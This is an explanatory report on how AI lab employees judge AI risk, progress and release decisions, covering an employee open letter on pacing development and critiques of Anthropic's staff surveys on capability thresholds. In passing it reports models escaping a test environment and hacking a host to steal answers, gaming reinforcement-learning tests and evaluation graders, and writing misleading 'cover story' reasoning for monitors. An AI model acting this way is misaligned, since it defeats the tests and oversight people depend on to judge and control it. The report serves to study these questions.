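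The most direct way to test whether insiders know more is to compare the accuracy of their forecasts with that of outsiders' forecasts. Staff and LEAP's experts could forecast the same public results six months ahead, under the same rules and for the same prizes. If staff do better only on their own company's models, they have useful information about those models. If they also do better on rivals' models, they probably understand AI progress better in general. If they do no better than superforecasters, outsiders would have little reason to prefer an insider's date for AGI to anyone else's.

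## How divided are staff over risk, release and pace?

An employee's forecast does not reveal what they want their company to do. Anthropic's August poll covered jobs, time savings and AI's abilities, but not whether to release a model or slow down. No other frontier developer seems to have published a staff poll on those questions. Outsiders know what staff think about them from an open letter, press reports and the employees who have spoken in public.

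### What did "Pacing the Frontier" ask for?

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces it in full. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control it. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

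The signatories wanted a way to slow AI down, but left open whether anyone should use it. A CNN wire story, which appeared as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), missed this and reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her he had talked to many of the signatories and "they don't want a pause".

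The letter's wording let people with very different fears sign it. The drafters wrote "pace" instead of "pause" and did not describe the worst outcomes, which thezvi considers a good way to win support. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking out of tests or future AI replacing humanity. The number of signatures therefore does not measure how much danger staff see.

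The late-July timing probably also led more people to sign. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### How many employees signed?

A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on launch day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The software developer Simon Willison gives a count of 1,324. According to thezvi, xAI was the only conspicuous absence.

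Many of the letter's signatories were senior, including Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. A recruiter and an account executive also signed, so not all the signatories were researchers.

On the evening of the launch, the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

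| | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google (compared with DeepMind's staff) | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Anthropic figure is the most reliable. Fortune also put the company's headcount above 5,000 in November, and dividing by 5,000 would raise the share only to 11%. The Google figure is less reliable because it divides the number of signatories from all of Google, including a security chief at Google Cloud, by the headcount of DeepMind alone. DeepMind's true share is probably lower.

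By the same headcount, about 24% of Anthropic's staff answered the August poll, more than twice as many people as signed the letter. Nobody has published the views of the other three-quarters on any of these questions.

Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's. They may be more worried, but they also had more encouragement. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic employees who signed in July were therefore agreeing with their company and its chief executive.

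OpenAI endorsed the letter too, so most signatories were hardly defying their employers. But The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A Meta employee's signature may therefore be better evidence of disagreement with the chief executive than an Anthropic employee's.

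Almost a quarter of the launch-day signatories, 267 people, withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy. But if people were reluctant to be named on a letter that their employers supported, staff who want something more drastic may be even more reluctant to say so.

### The case against slowing down

Some of the most specific arguments against slowing down come from signatories. Seventy of them left public comments, which often conflict, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

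Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous, but he thinks automated research could make it dangerous within a couple of years. If he is right, slowing down today would delay useful products and medical research for little gain in safety. Vie McCoy of OpenAI also opposes stopping, hopes AI will help eliminate death and disease, and promises to fight any permanent pause.

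Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while others advance. On this view, a slowdown could backfire because the developers most willing to slow down are probably the most careful, and the lead would pass to someone else. Moore therefore wants any slowdown to be international and enforceable, with no advantage for countries that stay out.

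Other signatories are more afraid of the enforcers. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines warns that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement "conflicted". He opposes regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, and distrusts governments with such powerful technology. His colleague Brandon Houghton adds that if rules cover only public models, the most advanced systems may stay private, where few people can examine them.

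It would be hard to satisfy all of these people at once. An authority strong enough to stop the cheating that Moore worries about might also have the concentrated power that Drago and Krisciunas fear. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he would rather have a carefully researched plan than one governments improvise in a crisis.

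Other signatories want to go much further than the letter. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, fears every path he can see that does not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it.

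Even "slow down" has several meanings. Grace Atwood of Anthropic uses it to mean putting more of the industry's effort into safety without slowing research overall. She and Clyde would both answer yes to a survey question about whether they wanted to slow down, although they want very different things.

Only 6% of the signatories left comments, so the comments show which arguments are circulating but not how common each one is. Employees who oppose even preparing for a slowdown are missing because the letter contained no position they could endorse.

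### Can the strongest models be released?

By November, staff were arguing about particular models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain.

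Mills's sources blame two problems in particular. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, which can include getting around their safety restrictions. Researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the reasoning that models wrote out before acting, but the most advanced models write out less of it, and some have produced misleading "cover story" reasoning for the people who monitor them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

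Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

Restricting a model to internal use would stop the public from misusing it, but would not stop it from escaping. One of the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face was a research prototype the company never intended to release. An employee who mainly fears misuse could therefore reasonably support internal deployment, while one who mainly fears loss of control would have little reason to feel safer.

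Anthropic made the same point in its reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited a delay in training a recent model. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. In the replies as Mills reports them, neither company disputed that many employees are worried.

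The article is good evidence that this debate is happening at both companies, because so many people described it separately, but it is weak evidence of how many employees are on each side. "Many employees" could mean a hundred people or several thousand. By Trask's figures, the two companies employ about 16,000 people, so two dozen sources would be about 0.15% of them even if they all worked there, and some did not.

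Press accounts also depend on whom reporters choose to interview and which employees choose to talk. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has a stronger reason to talk to a journalist than a colleague who thinks the safeguards are good enough. But the people who know most about the strongest models may be the least willing to talk, because the company could easily identify them.

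### One researcher leaves, others stay

Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" while he worked at Anthropic and resigned six weeks later. He announced his resignation on September 8, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

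Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported much of what he said about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

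Coxon had claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger called him correct, but his own estimate covers about six more years. Neither statement shows what a typical employee thinks. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) excerpts CNN reporting in which a former researcher says most people in the community would see "some chance" of AI killing everyone. That doesn't show what a typical employee thinks either, because someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% would both agree with it.

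Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Many senior people signed the July letter, which fits his claim, but this could also be because organisers have good reason to pursue famous names and a chief scientist has less to fear from signing than a new recruit.

Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. This is strong evidence that his warning was sincere and not an attempt to raise the value of his shares, though his view may still be rare among staff. He said he resigned partly out of hopelessness, which colleagues who stayed may not share.

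Dozens of people in the industry publicly supported him. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and expected many colleagues to feel the same. Thousands of other employees said nothing, and their silence is as hard to interpret as a choice not to sign a letter.

Some staff have doubts but have not reached a conclusion. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. He was "honestly not sure", but he wanted to know what a successful pace would look like. A yes-or-no question would have forced him to pick a side.

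### Agreeing on the risk, disagreeing on the remedy

Public statements by six current and former employees show how loosely people's views of the danger match what they want done about it:

| | The danger | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Take radical action to slow down |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Create the option to slow down; he remains at Anthropic |
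| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | Safety work may not keep up with new models | Prepare for a coordinated slowdown or a ban, perhaps soon |
| Aidan Clark, OpenAI | Unsure whether AI is moving too fast | Work out what a successful pace would be |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | The pace is not dangerous yet but could become so | Create the option to slow down |
| Nate Kratzer, Meta | Good outcomes are most likely, but the risk of catastrophe is serious | Create the option to slow down |

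Hubinger and Kratzer both signed the July letter, though they describe the danger very differently. Coxon and Hubinger are both alarmed, but one left Anthropic and the other stayed.

Two employees can give the same answer to a survey question about risk and opposite answers to one about whether their company should pause. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if the company carries on as it is. The first thinks a one-year pause would reduce the risk to 7%, because the company would use the time for safety research. The second thinks it would raise the risk to 12%, because a less careful rival would take the lead. Both might expect the risk to fall if every company had to pause at once.

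This is also why so many people could sign a request for international tools. The request avoids the question of what one company should do alone, on which the two employees disagree. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. An employee who is convinced by the second reason can believe that AI might cause human extinction and still work on it.

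The argument is often about China. According to Slashdot, Coxon's disagreement with Anthropic's leaders was about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to racing. The July signatories are also divided on this. Michael Thiessen of Google thinks China has shown a desire to cooperate on safety, while Alex Zhao of OpenAI fears that rivalry with China will push everyone into taking terrible risks. Better evidence about the danger of AI would not settle the disagreement, because it is mainly about what the two governments would agree to and whether each could check that the other was complying.

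### Do the divisions change anything?

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they did not think its leaders took safety seriously enough. When dissenters leave and start their own company, each company becomes more united and the differences between companies grow.

Hiring can have the reverse effect. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but the company now employs more than 5,000 people and has sold shares to the public. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic says it remains true to its original vision. The account is plausible, since few companies could hire thousands of people who all share the founders' main worry. But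 it comes from only five people, at least three of whom have left, which is too few to show how far the culture has changed.

Some of the harshest criticism now comes from outside. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered at its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The protest shows that Anthropic has lost allies in the safety movement, but not that its staff are divided.

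A small group of researchers can have a large influence even if most of their colleagues disagree. Curi reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) that companies compete so hard for the best researchers that some pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

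OpenAI told Curi that it values internal debate but that its policies depend on what it sees in its own technology. Executives were also facing a public backlash and more scrutiny after the summer's incidents, so they might have changed course without pressure from staff. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Even if the firings had nothing to do with their opinions, other employees may now be more careful about what they say, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell what they think.

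Staff may also lose influence as AI improves. A researcher who had recently left a top company told CNN that once models can do the work of many employees, those employees will have less bargaining power. Someone who expects that to happen by 2028 has more reason to speak out now than a colleague who expects it in 2045. Employees who speak out publicly may therefore have shorter timelines than those who stay quiet.

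## Can a staff survey show that a model is below a danger threshold?

Since 2025, Anthropic has gathered evidence for safety decisions by asking small groups of staff whether a new model could do a junior researcher's job. In February 2026, the answers of 16 people were its main reason for concluding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a capability threshold. A survey like this can provide a warning that a model may be close to a threshold, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is safely below one.

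### Why did Anthropic turn to its staff?

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, one threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

Anthropic used to check whether a model could replace a researcher by giving it automated research tasks. A model that fails a task most researchers could do probably can't replace one. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because a researcher's job includes a lot of work that no short test covers. Once a model passes nearly all the tasks, they no longer help show that it is below the threshold.

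*Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's analysis for the newsletter thezvi, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence about Opus 4.6. One task is to make a small program for AI chips run faster. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

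The next model also made the tests harder to trust. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported two kinds of cheating it had not seen on these tasks before. The model moved its calculations outside the timed part of one test, and in another it found the grader's data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded those runs from the scores.

Employees know things the tests miss, because they use the models for real research. Some said Opus 4.6 could finish a week of junior-level work in less than a day with some help. They also said it lacked "taste", lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans after learning something new. Tests with clear scores are bad at measuring those weaknesses, so asking staff was a sensible way to look for them, but it was difficult to turn their impressions into a yes-or-no answer.

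### Surveys for four models

Anthropic mainly asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher and how much more productive it made people:

| Model | Staff who answered | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Self-reported productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 | None thought so | 1.15 to about 2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Heavy users of Claude | Most said no | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
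| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Five gave an answer other than "unlikely"; Anthropic reported none after follow-up | 1.3 to 8 times, median 2, mean 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | One thought it already could; four gave it a 50% chance with three months of work | About 4 times (geometric mean) |

The standard for passing was loose. Anthropic would treat Opus 4.5 as below the threshold if most of the staff surveyed thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and most reported a speed-up of less than three times. The model could still have passed if a quarter of them had said it could do the job.

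The productivity figures do not closely track the models' abilities. The mean reported productivity multiplier fell from more than 3 for Opus 4.5 to about 2.5 for Opus 4.6, although the newer model was better. In groups this small, one very high answer can shift the mean a lot. If only one of the 16 people who assessed Opus 4.6 reported the highest gain, 700%, excluding that answer would lower the mean gain from 152% to about 115%.

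When asked whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, a slightly smaller share of staff gave worrying answers about the stronger model. For Opus 4.6, five of 16 people (31%) at first thought that it already could or was likely to within three months. For Mythos Preview, the stronger model, the figure was four or five of 18 (22% or 28%), depending on whether the person who thought it already could was one of the four. A survey that can't detect the difference between two generations of models is unlikely to detect when one of them crosses a danger threshold.

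### Five answers on Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, the company's grade for entry-level researchers, within three months. It told them to assume modest improvements to the model's scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Some of the five had given inconsistent answers. They thought the model could replace a researcher, but also said that it probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, or that it made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five, but did not report contacting the eleven who had said "unlikely".

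After these conversations, Anthropic reported in the system card that none of the 16 thought the model could become a replacement within three months. It said each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Outsiders know about the five only because Anthropic disclosed them, along with the original split of eleven, three and two. Anthropic also warned that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

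The company's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, described the survey more briefly, stating that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold as defined.

METR began its official review of that argument on March 6. Anthropic gave it the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and METR found that one of the five people had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but we still don't know how the person would have answered the intended question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the result more accurately, saying that after follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

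METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covered the Risk Report as Anthropic first published it. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections, which METR expected after their discussions. Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to the report's mention of scaffolding improvements, to match what the survey had asked. METR (2026) published both versions in May and advised readers to use the original.

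### What else did METR object to?

METR also rated the survey's lowest answer option as a significant problem, which neither correction would have fixed. That option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so staff who thought that Opus 4.6 had no chance of replacing a junior researcher had to choose the same answer as a colleague who put the chance at 45%. METR pointed out that the answers were therefore consistent with any level of risk between 0% and 50%.

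Mowshowitz also objects that if an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, the company has not ruled it out. He adds that the first model to cross it probably won't convince many people that it has, so Anthropic should expect few confident "yes" answers whether or not a model has crossed it. He still thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with the safeguards it had. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he quotes, thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt.

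The survey's wording may also have biased staff towards answering "unlikely". Its title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for the next level of safeguards, and staff read in the first line that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The most important question was in a table whose heading described abilities that an L4 has and "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees who did expect to see them had to contradict the heading.

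METR rated both the framing and the follow-up conversations as minor issues. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer when a colleague messages them than when they fill in a form. METR had no reason to think anyone had pressed the five hard, though it had seen only summaries.

Contacting only the five people who gave alarming answers biased the result, even if every conversation was fair, because the number of alarming answers could fall but not rise. Some of the other eleven might have been thinking of a harder threshold than the real one, or might have become more impressed with the model on reflection, but Anthropic gave them no similar chance to change their answers.

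The argument itself also had a gap, because AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing anyone. METR gives the example of AI that writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the direction. Every survey participant could truthfully answer that such a model could not replace a junior researcher, and progress could still become dangerously fast.

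METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

METR's agreement suggests that Anthropic's conclusion was correct, but it does not show that Anthropic had good enough evidence when it released the model in February, because the months of public use came later. Anthropic also had the power to veto METR's review. The review was published without redactions, but METR wants future agreements to leave out the veto.

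### What can sixteen answers show?

Statistics can show how much a sample of 16 reveals about a larger group. Suppose that the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers. A Wilson interval gives the range of true percentages that fit the survey result reasonably well:

range = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of people who answered, *p* is the share who said yes, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If five of 16 said yes, *p* is 0.31 and the interval runs from about 14% to 56%. The original answers are therefore compatible with anywhere from one in seven researchers to more than half of them thinking that Opus 4.6 would probably qualify.

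When nobody says yes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to *z*² ÷ (*n* + *z*²). For 16 people that is 3.84 ÷ 19.84, or about 19%. So even if all 16 had clearly answered "unlikely", almost a fifth of the company's researchers might have disagreed. Counting the missing answer as a yes would give one yes out of 16 and a range from 1% to 28%.

The earlier survey on Sonnet 4.5 was even weaker evidence. None of the seven respondents said yes, but that result is consistent with up to 35% of staff saying yes. To lower that limit to 5%, Anthropic would need 73 respondents who all said no.

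These percentages describe how many colleagues would give a particular answer, not the probability that the model is dangerous. Even if Anthropic removed the sampling error by asking every researcher it employs, they could all be wrong.

One company can get fewer yes answers than another even if its staff put the chance of a yes higher on average. Suppose two companies each ask 16 employees the question about Opus 4.6. At the first, everyone puts the chance at 45%, so they all tick "unlikely" and the company reports 0 of 16. At the second, 15 people put it at 1% and one puts it at 60%, so the company reports 1 of 16. The first company's result looks more reassuring, although its average estimate is 45% and the second's is less than 5%.

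To turn a survey result into a probability, Anthropic would also need to know how staff answer when a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose that before the survey there was a 20% chance that Opus 4.6 could do the job. Suppose also that the chance of nobody saying yes is 90% for a model below the threshold and 30% for one above it. Then a result of 0 of 16 lowers the probability to 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 8%. If Mowshowitz is right and staff would miss the first such model 80% of the time, the result lowers the probability only from 20% to about 18%.

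Nobody knows how often staff raise false alarms or how often they miss a model above the threshold. A company can estimate the false alarm rate by surveying staff about models that later turn out to be below the threshold, but it can't estimate the miss rate until it has built at least one model above it.

The threshold, whether a model can replace a junior researcher, is also an imperfect measure of danger. A model that meets it could do no harm because the company monitors it well, and one that falls short might still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

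### How well do people judge what AI does for them?

METR doubted the survey partly because developers have been wrong about AI's effect on their own work. In METR's early 2025 trial on 246 tasks, experienced developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they were 19% slower on average when they could use it (METR, 2025).

That result is old, and METR has struggled to update it. The trial only works if developers do some of their tasks without AI, and fewer of them now want to. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers in a newer trial were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so METR thinks its newer estimate is likely too low.

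Surveys probably overstate how much AI helps. For a report in May, METR (2026) asked people about their AI tools, and the median respondent said the tools made them 3 times as fast. The same people said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Someone who uses AI to produce three times as many charts has not tripled the value of their work if nobody needed the extra ones.

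Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own employees reported the smallest increase of any group. METR suspects this is because they had its earlier findings in mind, which is a reason to doubt the higher answers from everyone else. But they might also have overcorrected, since a 2025 result about developers who were new to these tools is weak evidence about people who have now used them for a year.

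Records of work do not settle the question. According to Anthropic, its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line of code is as good as before, this implies a researcher's total output has more than doubled (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI also tends to make code easier to write, so a team might merge code that it once would not have thought worth writing.

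If employees generally overrate AI, a "no" from them could be more convincing, since even people who are too impressed with the model don't think it can replace a colleague. But METR's evidence is mostly about how much faster people work with AI. Anthropic asked employees to forecast what a model could do after three months of improvements to its tools, and METR was especially sceptical that people could judge this for a model they had used only briefly.

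Doubts about self-reports date back to Opus 4.5. Hjalmar Wijk, who later worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic, suspected that the company's staff gave inflated answers. But according to wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, he also thought Anthropic had published very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon.

### From a fourfold gain to faster progress

The gap between productivity and progress became much more important with Mythos Preview. Staff said it made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers. For example, the geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4, while their ordinary mean is 5.

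By then the threshold had changed. In February it had been the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. By April, a model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to accelerate AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. If the employee who thought Mythos Preview could already do an entry-level job was right, the model might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

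Anthropic argued that a fourfold gain in productivity fell far short of doubling the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas and more work brings diminishing returns. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a gain roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported.

In a simple model, the pace of progress equals productivity raised to a fixed power, *e*. If, as estimated, productivity has to rise 40-fold to double the pace, then *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold productivity gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If *e* were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace, and Mythos Preview would have reached the threshold. The decision therefore depended more on the value of *e*, which staff were never asked about, than on their survey answers.

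In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research called the fourfold productivity figure from Anthropic's staff survey more or less the only direct public evidence of how much AI was accelerating the company's work. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people had spent answering it, or to say so if the company considered the survey low-effort. METR later said it suspected the figure was too high.

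Anthropic also checked its staff's more dramatic claims. In the first weeks of internal use, several people said Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than they had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had written. This is good evidence that first impressions can be too generous. As with Opus 4.6, though, the company followed up mainly on claims that made the model look capable, and it acknowledged that this could bias the result.

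This time Anthropic did not contact the staff who thought that the model could replace a junior researcher. It suspected that some of them would change their answers if it did. It may have been right, but keeping the original answers made the result easier to interpret.

The system card also described what the model got wrong, which was more informative than the vote. After one attempt to make some code run faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. A user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model wrote, some of them after asking it to check its facts. Readers can judge whether a competent junior researcher would do these things. However, Anthropic chose the examples, so they show that the model had weaknesses but not how often those weaknesses mattered.

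### How close was the threshold by late 2026?

By September, Anthropic no longer reported a staff survey as part of this decision. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the most important evidence was the company's own daily use of the model, in which the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. This is still staff judgement, but without a count of who agreed, it gives outsiders less to examine than the earlier vote of 16 people, which METR was able to criticise.

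Anthropic had other evidence besides the staff survey. A test called CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a real problem that engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. METR also tested the model for ten working days and concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects that last several weeks.

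A model could reach the threshold either by replacing researchers or by speeding up progress, and the second was getting much closer. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

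The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, which is what readers most needed to know. The "0 of 16" result for Opus 4.6 left out the same information. Both showed only which side of the threshold the company thought the model was on.

On November 2, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Three days later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

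Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks Anthropic has already met the two conditions in its policy. As she reads them, overall progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible reason for the speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the confidential evidence.

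Much of this dispute is about whether AI alone has to double the pace of progress, or whether overall progress can double with AI as a plausible cause. METR estimates that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. The threshold looks crossed under the looser reading, but AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to only about 1.8 times the earlier one, which falls short of the stricter reading. In September Anthropic said that it had not seen a sustained twofold acceleration "attributable" to AI, which suggests that it uses the stricter reading.

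The measurements are too uncertain to settle the question under either reading. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop progress from accelerating further. If that is right, whether the safeguards are ready matters more than whether the threshold was crossed in July or will be crossed next spring.

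METR's investigators still drew on staff judgement, using employee surveys and interviews with about 15 people alongside data on performance, computing power and staffing. Anthropic had also relied on interviews in April, when its models' scores began to rise faster. The people involved said they had made the key advances without much help from AI, so the company did not count the acceleration towards its threshold. Few outsiders can check such accounts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

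### Repairing the surveys

Better tests might reduce the need for staff surveys, but tests are not keeping up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Companies will probably keep relying on what their researchers notice.

METR's most useful suggestion is to let people give any percentage, or at least to offer an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)". If all 16 employees had chosen that option for Opus 4.6, their average estimate would have been below 1%. With the options they had, the average could have been almost 50%. People may not be good at telling a 1% chance from a 5% chance, but they can tell either from a 45% chance.

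METR also recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how much access people had to the model and for how long. Access matters because an employee who has used a model for two days may not know what it can do with better tools. Neutral wording is easy, but a larger sample is harder to arrange before a release if only a few dozen people have used the model enough to judge it. Adding people who have barely tried it would narrow the statistical range without adding much knowledge.

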